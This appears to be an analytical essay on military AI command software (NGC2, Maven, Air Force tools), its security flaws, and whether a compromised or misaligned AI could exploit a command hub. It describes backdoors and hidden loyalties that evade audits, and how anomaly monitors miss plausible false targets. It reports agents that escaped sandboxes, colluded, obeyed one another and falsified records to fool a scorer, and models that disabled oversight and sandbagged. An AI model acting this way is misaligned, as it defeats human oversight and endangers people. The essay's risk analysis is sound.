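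A compromised tool at a battle manager's console could therefore suggest a cyberattack but not order one, as long as the network also blocks such orders from that console.

An AWACS controller who recommended committing fighters was advising a flight leader who knew more about fighters than the controller did. The new tools recommend satellites, destroyers and missile batteries to people who may know little about them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he doesn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. When he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of an aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger.

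The software is therefore most helpful when its user is least able to check its plans. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programs, argued in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article for starting with narrow uses, where people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. Choosing a fighter's missile fits that description, but planning an operation with aircraft, satellites and cyberattacks doesn't. One way to check such a plan is to have a specialist review each part. MASH took a step toward this by putting Guardians on the crews, where they could judge the space options.

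### Whether airmen will trust it

Many operators were skeptical when DASH 3 began. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told DVIDS that she had doubted software could handle something so nuanced, but came to trust it as a starting point. She said some of its plans were "about 80% solutions." That seems about the right amount of trust, because operators who expect to finish a plan themselves have a reason to read what the software produced.

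Other people have trusted AI less. The War Zone reports that in 2025 a senior Pentagon official said fewer than 2 percent of the department's workforce used AI in their jobs. It also describes earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

By September 2026 the discussion had moved on to agents. Tucker (2026) argues in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depend on trust, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions matter most, because an agent allowed to send orders could assign tasks to forces whether or not anyone trusted it.

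More trust is an improvement only if the software deserves it. The public results from these trials mostly measure speed, quantity and validity, and don't show how well people separate good proposals from bad ones. The Air Force could test this by planting plans with known flaws, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, near the top of the list and counting how many the battle managers approve.

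## Shared command software: NGC2 and Maven, 2025 and 2026

The Air Force's trial tools only made suggestions in simulated battles. Over the same two years, American forces began using other command software on live ranges and in war. The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects a division's sensors, commanders and guns through shared data. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. The hub of each system is a software platform that people can use wherever they have an account and a connection, so neither needs a blockhouse or an aircraft.

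### The common data layer

The Army's older command programs each handled one job, such as artillery or supplies, and kept their own data. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers that would bring this data together. The transport layer carries data by radio, satellite and other links. The infrastructure layer consists of the computers. The data layer above it stores and shares information, and the top layer consists of the applications soldiers use.

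In July 2025 the Army agreed to pay a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million over 11 months for a prototype, which went to the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. One battalion and its higher headquarters had tried an early version that March.

Suppose a drone reports the position of an enemy vehicle. The data layer first converts the report from the drone's format into one that other programs can read. A registry, a directory of available data and services, lets the artillery software find the report. If the report is on another unit's server, federation tools let the software read it. In the version the Army chose in 2026, the company Raft supplies these three functions. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry form a mesh that shares data between computers near the front and the cloud, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data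 baseline* (2026).

The common layer saves engineers a lot of work because each type of sensor or shooter connects to it only once. At Project Convergence in 2021, linking every sensor type directly to every shooter type would have taken 285 connections, while connecting all 34 types to a common layer would have taken 34.

Because the applications share one conversion step, a single alteration to it can affect many of them. If an intruder changed that step so that it shifted the position in every drone report 500 meters east, all the applications would show the same wrong position. A soldier could catch the error by comparing the map with the drone's own video, but not by opening a second application.

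### How a fire mission passes through NGC2

In the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, AI models identify possible targets in sensor data and nominate them. The commander then decides whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). The Artillery Execution Suite turns the decision into a digital mission and sends it to the guns.

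The suite replaces software the Army had used for more than 30 years. In May 2025 the new software sent a mission to a HIMARS rocket launcher, whose crew went through the steps without firing. In September the 4th Infantry Division used it with live howitzers. Anduril claimed that crews fired 26 missions with it and needed only seconds, while a crew using the old software struggled with delays. Anduril sells the suite, and its comparison doesn't cover whether the shells landed any closer to their targets.

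NGC2 therefore controls the picture of the battlefield that commanders see, and its target nominations are a kind of recommendation. It also transmits the battery's orders. As with FIRESTORM, it isn't clear whether the software would block a mission that no commander had approved, or whether only Army procedure prevents one from being sent.

A soldier still pulls the lanyard, so the final step in firing stays with the gun crew. But a howitzer crew usually can't see its target and aims where the mission directs. It might notice an order to fire toward its own side, but not that somebody had changed the target's coordinates by half a mile.

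### The memo of September 5, 2025

Any soldier with a tablet can use NGC2, so the software has to control what each user can see and change. In September 2025 it barely did this. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk." The likely danger was an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access." BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, describes three main problems.

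The first was that any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need. Someone who stole a supply clerk's login could have read the division's plans and located its batteries. Chiulli warned about people seeing and misusing classified information. The thief could also have changed targets if the open access covered the functions inside each application, but the Reuters report doesn't establish that it did.

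Open access matters more as a system grows. A later exercise used more than 2,500 devices. If each one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into an intruder's hands during a campaign, and these chances were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be

$$1-0.999^{2500} \approx 0.92.$$

The Army would then have to expect an intruder somewhere on the network. Open access would give that intruder all the data, while proper limits on each account would restrict the intruder to one soldier's share.

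NGC2 also kept no log of what users did. Without a log, investigators who found a false target couldn't have traced the account that entered it or worked out what else that account had changed. They might not have been able to tell sabotage from a typing mistake. A dishonest insider would have had less fear of being caught, and the actions of an AI agent using a soldier's account would also have gone unrecorded.

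NGC2 also ran third-party applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws. Three others each had over 200 flaws that the Army still needed to assess, some of which may have been harmless. A serious flaw can let an intruder take over an application without a password and do whatever the application is allowed to do. In a mapping program, the intruder might hide an enemy unit from every soldier who uses the map.

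Together, these weaknesses could have let an intruder enter through a flawed application, use the open access to read the rest of the system, and leave no record.

Chiulli also thought the Army was adding capabilities too quickly, and Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Twelve days after the memo, the 4th Infantry Division was moving all its artillery to the new suite, the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future* reports. The division was on a training range in Colorado, where an intruder could have done far less harm than in a war. A prototype is also the right place to find such flaws, as long as someone fixes them before the system is used more widely.

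### Whether the Army fixed it

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir replied more narrowly that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That could be true even if the whole memo was accurate, because the worst code flaws it listed were in third-party applications.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer on this. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Garciga said the Army had solved most of the problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work.

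In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, officials say that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering NGC2, and that scanning continued afterward. The Army also turned away companies that couldn't meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command, which defends the service's networks, assessed NGC2's defenses during the past year's tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

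The quarantine is the best evidence of improvement, because the Army in 2025 had no way to see what users were doing. But this kind of monitoring looks for unusual behavior, and the application behaves normally when an intruder logs in as an artillery officer and enters a plausible false target. Scans are also better at finding careless code than malicious code that a supplier has hidden well. The measures in the Axios report do least to answer the complaint about open access. Officials mention layered security controls behind a simpler login, but don't say whether those controls now limit each soldier to the data the job requires.

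No published independent test appears to confirm the repair. The officials who vouch for it work for the Army or the companies that sell the system. Army Cyber Command is the most independent of these sources because it is separate from the office that buys NGC2, but it has not published its results. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division trained under simulated cyberattacks, but the Army did not say in its announcement whether any of them succeeded.

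Independent testing may also have become harder to get. 3DTested, a weak source that seems to copy a trade article, cites a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office. In December 2025, however, Congress was considering a bill that would withhold half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

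### From two data layers to one

For most of a year the Army tested two versions of NGC2. Lockheed Martin led work on a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, while Anduril's team equipped the 4th. On June 22, 2026, the Army announced that Anduril would lead a single baseline for both divisions, with Palantir and Raft as partners. According to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, Lattice will be the command and control backbone in both. Lockheed remains with the 25th, where it now helps install the Anduril-led data layer.

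The Army had good reason to pick a single data layer, because units with different layers would have trouble fighting together, and NGC2 was meant to solve that problem. But a flaw in the common baseline could reach every unit that adopts it, while one in Lockheed's layer would probably have affected only the 25th Infantry Division.

In July 2026 about 10,000 soldiers tested NGC2 for ten days in the Mojave Desert, and afterward the Army declared it ready for wider use. A DefenseScoop reporter spent four days there, and the resulting article, *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), gives a more mixed account. Soldiers liked the live map of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. But equipment overheated, and the division's commander said his troops cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Soldiers also had frequent connection problems, and some applications left out data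 they needed.

Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. These maps would also help against tampering, since they can't be altered remotely. Units will probably stop making them as the tablets improve.

On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The first $162.8 million is for extending the data layer to I Corps, the headquarters for four divisions in the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Anduril expects to finish there by the end of 2027, which would take NGC2 from a battalion to a corps in under three years. III Armored Corps in Texas is already receiving NGC2's basic layers.

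Anduril argues that no single company should control every part of the Army's command system, and that a common data layer helps prevent this by making suppliers easy to replace. This is true of the companies that write applications, but the layer itself is much harder to replace because everything else depends on it. More than 60 companies already contribute, and Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reports another $93.6 million for nine companies to write more applications. The Army is therefore adding many small suppliers, each a possible way in for attackers, around a core that a few companies control.

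### How Maven works and who uses it

NGC2 is for Army units, while Maven serves all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the system to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

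Maven displays drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one map. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. An AI model marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user can select the target, see which aircraft or weapons are available, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm ranks the options. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

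CSIS describes Maven as software that shows users the battlefield, recommends actions and transmits their orders. That description is based partly on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which don't show what happens between the user's order and the weapon. The order presumably goes to a crew, who still have to fire, so there is no good evidence that Maven controls the release of weapons.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Lingel and colleagues at RAND had wanted machines to take over such transfers. Maven now handles them, which removes the chances those people had to notice something wrong.

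Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September 22, according to figures a senior Pentagon official gave that day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On October 1 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Before that, only selected Marine units could use it, and only on a secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). An intruder now has more accounts to steal. How useful a stolen account would be depends on its permissions, and the Pentagon hasn't published how many of the 100,000 users can order a strike.

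Maven is also taking over other kinds of work. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the Pentagon is adding data on supplies, budgets and unit readiness. Stanley wants planners to see 90 days ahead, because the Iran war showed how fast the United States could use up its munitions. That is sensible, but it could also make a false number more damaging. If an intruder overstated the stock of a missile, the same platform might recommend the missile for strikes and indicate to supply staff that they didn't need to order more.

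### Maven in the Iran war

Pentagon officials say Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and 13,000 in 38 days. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once and planners had probably chosen most of the first day's targets long before, so the average doesn't show how long each decision took.

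The figures show that commanders relied heavily on Maven, but not how many of the targets were correct or how many Maven found rather than displayed. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigor, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were probably collecting and moving information rather than checking it, but far fewer people would still be in a position to question a false target presented by Maven.

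On March 9, nine days after the war began, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that he wanted to give Maven stable funding and make AI-enabled decisions central to connecting sensors with shooters, and that the change would also allow rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. These measures would be useful, but every combatant command was already using Maven when Feinberg gave the order.

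### The commercial models inside Maven

A Palantir product connects large language models to Maven's data. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, have the model analyze documents, and look for patterns in thousands of detections. One tool lets them set up interactive assistants with access to their organization's information. Another lets people who can't program build and release functions that run on a language model. A former technology chief of the project said the models can also help develop courses of action.

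Anthropic supplied the first of these models, Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic's contract permit "any lawful use," but the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their military work. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, although a California court had found it excessive in August. It also reports that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic in Maven. No other source reviewed here confirms the replacement, and CSIS had earlier said it was unclear which model would replace Claude.

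The supplier of whichever model Maven uses has some influence over the hub. Il Foglio reports that officials accused Anthropic of setting off Claude's internal safeguards during the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and so endangering the people involved. If safeguards make a model refuse a request, they could stop an unlawful order, but they could also leave troops without the model's help during a fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that the department should never again depend on one model. Having several would also let users compare their answers, though all the models would use the same Maven data.

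### The Pentagon's policy on agents

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, sets a goal of deploying new commercial models in Pentagon systems within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). That leaves little time to test how a model behaves inside a targeting system, and good results from the previous version are only partial evidence that the new one will perform well.

The strategy also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and it lists security approvals and testing among the obstacles to remove. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define "alignment," so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices rather than whether AI systems pursue their intended aims. Either way, officials will find it harder to justify delaying an agent for more testing.

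One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The Department of War's press release announcing the launch, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a more limited role, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets by themselves. The department also promises rigorous testing. Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from a company called Lumbra.

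By this description, the agents only describe the situation and recommend actions. They would still have a good deal of influence, because a commander can't consider a development that the agents never report. A spokesman's assurance is also weaker than a technical limit. If an agent runs under the account of a user who can order strikes, somebody has to make sure that the agent can't order them.

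Other agents are already running in Maven. During the Iran war, specialists at U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in two weeks, aiming to have a first version of each within 24 hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which is based on a single interview, reports that they used a Palantir tool that coordinates and retrains agents. One application took about 15 seconds to produce a summary that used to take four or five people hours. About half of the applications are still in use, and some of Transportation Command's data goes directly to the Central Command commander's dashboard.

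These tools mostly summarize and forecast, so a mistake in one would be less dangerous than a false strike order. But commanders plan strikes around fuel, cargo and open airfields. The Pentagon's assurance about Agent Network covers selecting and striking targets, but not an agent redirecting a drone or changing a fuel record, either of which could alter what a commander believes before approving a strike.

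## Could a compromised or misaligned system inherit the hub's power?

Writing on AI takeover usually starts with a system that has no power and must acquire some, perhaps by breaking into computers or persuading people to help it. A system running a military hub could skip most of that work, because the sensors and shooters are already connected and their crews are used to acting on what the hub sends. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that countries would build very advanced AI into their military systems within a few years for fear that rivals would otherwise dominate them. By 2026 the Pentagon was running language models inside Maven, though probably less capable ones than he had in mind.

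*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also predicts that people will hand over control themselves. It describes governments bringing AI into decisions about war because they believe the other side is doing so, and says the companies selling the technology may have exaggerated the threat.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a small group of people carry out a coup, even if the AI systems had no aims of their own. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did these people's work would remove this obstacle, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.

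*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A command hub is critical and well connected by design, so most of the argument about hubs is over permissions. The report notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take seriously even the possibility that it leads to human extinction.

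### The argument in five premises

For a battle manager, the argument requires all of the following to be true:

1. Units act on orders that reach them through the hub in the proper form.
2. An AI component can write those orders or change the information behind them.
3. The fault stays hidden long enough to do serious harm.
4. The units have no independent way to check an order in time.
5. The hub reaches a large part of the force.

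The five premises of this argument tend to be true together. A program that can change the picture can also change the evidence that would expose it, and a unit that gets all its information from the hub has no other way to check an order. If the premises were unrelated and each had an even chance of being true, all five would be true only about 3 percent of the time, which is why a five-part argument can sound more likely than it is. The answer also depends on whether the fault came from an outside intruder, a backdoor, a misaligned model, or a superior who misuses a system that works perfectly.

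### Intruders and backdoors

An outside intruder can misuse a hub without AI. A saboteur at a SAGE console, for example, could have launched a Bomarc at an airliner. AI changes how much help the intruder gets.

A narrow optimizer has no aims of its own, but an intruder can make it work against its owners by altering its data, as in the FIRESTORM example. An agent would be more useful to an intruder because it can work out the steps itself. If the intruder told it to keep aircraft away from a certain valley until morning, it might lower the valley's priority, send the nearest tanker elsewhere and write a plausible explanation for both.

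In a memo on NGC2, the Army warned of undetectable access to the 2025 prototype. This is the best public evidence that an intruder could get in, though the memo describes weaknesses rather than an attack. The published accounts of FIRESTORM, NGC2 and Maven include no case of an intruder redirecting a weapon, but a military would have good reasons to keep such a case secret.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone builds into a program to appear only under a chosen condition. A supplier or insider who plants one doesn't have to break in, because the hub's owners install the program themselves and give it credentials. A careful reviewer might find a backdoor in an optimizer, where it is ordinary code, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code.

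Testing may not find the backdoor either. Suppose the condition occurs in one of every million messages, and the testers try 50,000 messages chosen at random. Their chance of seeing the hidden behavior even once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{50{,}000} \approx 0.05.$$

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to have a hidden loyalty that could escape audits of their outward behavior. It cites earlier work in which a small number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor. These results show that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that anyone has planted one in a military model. A spy would also have to predict which model the military would choose and how it would use that model, but an employee of the company that adapts the model for the hub would know both.

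### Misaligned models

A model may be misaligned even if no one has tampered with it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

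In another example, closer to battle management, researchers trained models using people's judgments of the models' answers, and the models became better at convincing the judges without becoming better at answering. If a company trained a planning tool using data on which proposals battle managers accept, the tool could learn to write plans that look sound to tired officers. A program that only calculated fuel and range from fixed rules would not learn to persuade anyone.

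Models have also behaved deceptively in laboratory tests. Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs," then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on tests when told that high scores would restrict their use. Models now regularly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a military trial is weaker evidence of how they would behave in war. But researchers designed many of these situations to provoke bad behavior, and Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that the models usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect.

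### The agent incidents of 2026

Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested several models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed," though none involved control of weapons.

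METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things." An AI system can therefore go far beyond its permissions without wanting power for its own sake.

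Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. War also produces impossible tasks. An agent ordered to stop every drone from reaching a base may not have enough missiles, and its developers need to know whether it would report the shortage or try to take another unit's missiles.

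The agents also took orders from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because this was outside its assignment. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents had in effect made their own hub, in which agents acted on messages that nobody had the authority to send. Some agents declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

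METR (2026) rates incidents separately on how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. The July agents far exceeded their limits. They also falsified parts of some records of their own actions to fool the scorer, mostly in small tests. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." Agents trying to hide from people might have been harder to catch.

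The conditions were unusually permissive. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The independent investigators had only six days at OpenAI and read the records largely with AI agents, which they acknowledge were often unreliable.

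The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their permissions, but weaker evidence of how often a military version would, because the companies were often testing difficult cases on purpose.

The July incident also weakens the judgment Bengio and colleagues made five months earlier that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods. The agents in the incident kept shared projects going for days. But Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can't regain control or can do so only at extreme cost, and the incident doesn't meet that definition because OpenAI stopped the agents.

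### A superior who misuses a system that obeys

Suppose a general who has decided to overthrow the government logs in to a hub with his own credentials. He orders some units to block roads and others to stay in their barracks. Nothing in the system is compromised or misaligned. The software sends the orders correctly, and every security check correctly confirms that they came from the general.

This is the route Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about most directly, and most of the evidence for it concerns people rather than AI. Officers have always been able to abuse their authority. A modern hub would let a single officer reach many more units without going through subordinate commanders who might object. Senior Air Force commanders have already tried to direct missions this way, though for ordinary military reasons.

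*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will want to replace people with AI that is faster and cheaper. It says human control has helped prevent nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow people to disobey. If an AI agent replaced the staff officers between the general and the units, fewer people would be there to notice what the general was doing.

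An agent could refuse to help with a coup, but only if a company built it to refuse and the military accepted it. A coup would still be unlawful under the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic permit "any lawful use," but a model that always accepted its user's word on what was lawful would not obstruct one.

A general who removed everyone who might disobey him would also remove the people who could help him stop the software if it turned out to be misaligned.

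### What the military systems could do

The premise about altering the hub's output is the hardest to test, because militaries seldom publish what their software has permission to send. The public accounts support the following comparison:

| System | What the software could change | Could it send an order without a person's approval? | Who might catch a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | The picture and the courses fighters flew | It could guide weapons automatically, but people committed them | The pilot of a fighter, but nobody aboard a Bomarc |
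| ABMS, as designed in 2020 | Shared data, the picture and recommendations | Unclear | Crews with their own sensors |
| FIRESTORM | The choice of weapon for each target | Unclear | The commander, if a drone's video arrived separately |
| Air Force trial tools, 2025–26 | Lists of options and plans | No, and the battles were simulated | A battle manager with enough time and knowledge |
| NGC2 | Target nominations and the shared picture | Unclear | Soldiers who could see the original video |
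| Maven | Marked targets and ranked options | The Pentagon says its new agents won't select or strike targets | The user or the crew, depending on the weapon |

All six systems could show a false picture or offer a bad choice, leading an honest commander to send the wrong order. That is enough to support the weaker version of the premise. The stronger version, in which software sends an order that nobody approved, has not been proven for any system in the table. Whether it is possible often depends on whether a person's click is technically required or required only by a rule.

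*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) asserts, but does not demonstrate, that Project Maven and Chinese military systems already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. The pace of the strikes on Iran makes this plausible for some targets, but the public figures don't show how long anyone spent checking each one.

The premise that units obey has better support. The B-1B crew that attacked Baghdad in 2003 trusted the coordinates it received from an AWACS. Military units could not fight if every crew demanded proof of every order. But obedience depends on the order making sense. Crews accepted the order to fly higher over Iraq in 1991 because they had seen the ground fire themselves. An intruder or a misaligned agent would therefore have the most success with orders that resemble those the unit expects.

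### How long a fault can stay hidden

In the July incident, an agent sent the first unauthorized message to another agent on May 12, during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. The fault stayed hidden for weeks mainly because nobody connected the evidence.

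Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16. But it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A military that found false orders in its hub might also be able to block them before it knew whether to blame an enemy, a supplier or the model itself. If it guessed wrong during a crisis, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

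OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for a research laboratory, but on the first day in Iran, American forces struck an average of about 21 targets every 30 minutes.

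How long the fault has to stay hidden depends on what it does. If it orders one false artillery mission, it only has to stay hidden until the guns fire. A long series of false strikes would be harder to hide, because soldiers would inspect the craters and find the wrong wreckage. Omissions could go unnoticed for much longer. If the software never recommends attacking a certain headquarters, there is no strike to investigate, and commanders may think the headquarters was a low priority.

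War could make this kind of detection harder. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that wars other than those between great powers could lead countries to deploy badly aligned AI in a hurry and give it more power where people are scarce, and could make its failures harder to notice, explain and stop. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and note that AI could have the opposite effect if it helps people instead of replacing them. The Iran war gives some support to the point about haste, since U.S. Transportation Command built about 33 AI applications in two weeks, but it doesn't show that any of them was misaligned.

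### Independent checks and reach

Whether a unit can check an order in time depends largely on the weapon. A fighter pilot may have a radar and a view of the target, while a howitzer crew usually has neither. Battle managers are also losing one check as they move from radar aircraft to ground centers.

Maven now has the widest reach of any of these hubs, but the Pentagon hasn't published how many Maven users can order a strike. NGC2 controls more of the steps between a commander and a gun, but far fewer units have it.

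A fault in a shared model can also affect more systems than a stolen login, which gives an intruder only that user's permissions. A backdoor or an unintended aim would be present everywhere the model runs, and copies with different tasks might still work together, as OpenAI's agents did. Current evidence makes it plausible that a faulty AI component could misdirect some attacks or hide something important from many commanders, but the evidence that it could direct most of the American force is much weaker.

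### Objections

Most of this software only makes recommendations, which seriously limits its power. A commander can ignore a recommendation, and the Air Force's trial tools controlled no weapons. But a tool that ranks hundreds of options largely determines which few the commander reads. It can't make a commander give up a target he already wants to attack, so its influence is greatest when the commander has no plan of his own and little time.

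Most weapons also need a person to fire them. A pilot or gun crew can refuse an obviously wrong order, so a mass attack on the force's own bases is unlikely to succeed. Crews are less likely to catch an ordinary-looking order based on false information. In 1994, F-15 pilots shot down two American helicopters even after flying past to look at them. Human control is weaker for weapons without crews, since a person may only approve the launch from a console. In a missile defense that fires under conditions approved in advance, there may be nobody reviewing each shot.

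The best argument against a complete takeover is that soldiers can refuse. Suppose a hub sends 20 false orders to different units, and each unit independently has only a 10 percent chance of becoming suspicious and refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

A larger plot is therefore easier to expose than a single false strike, as long as a unit that refuses can warn the others without going through the hub. The calculation is too optimistic if all 20 units see the same convincing false picture, because their chances of becoming suspicious are no longer independent. Soldiers are also less likely to refuse an order to wait than an order to shoot at their own side. A coup might need only a few loyal units to act while the hub tells the rest to stay where they are.

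Finally, military networks are patchy and varied, which for now is a largely sound reason to doubt that an AI system could use them to command an army. NGC2's antennas, for example, have been cooled with icy T-shirts. The services still have different programs and data formats, so an intruder who learned one of them would have to start again with the next. Patchiness can also help an attacker, though, because staff used to late data and missing messages may treat tampering as another fault. And the Pentagon is spending billions of dollars to make its networks more reliable and compatible, so this protection will weaken if those programs succeed.

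## One place to oversee or one place to seize

A hub's connections could let an intruder misdirect much of a force, but they could also let a commander see what every AI agent is doing and stop one that has gone wrong. Whether a hub makes a faulty AI system more or less dangerous depends on who can use those connections and how many people have to agree to their use.

### The case for one center

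Suppose on the same night one agent diverts a tanker, another cancels a satellite pass, and a third lowers the priority of a suspected headquarters. Each change looks routine to the unit it affects. An officer who reads all three in one log might notice that they concern the same valley. A shared log and someone assigned to read it might also have exposed the agents behind the Hugging Face attack sooner.

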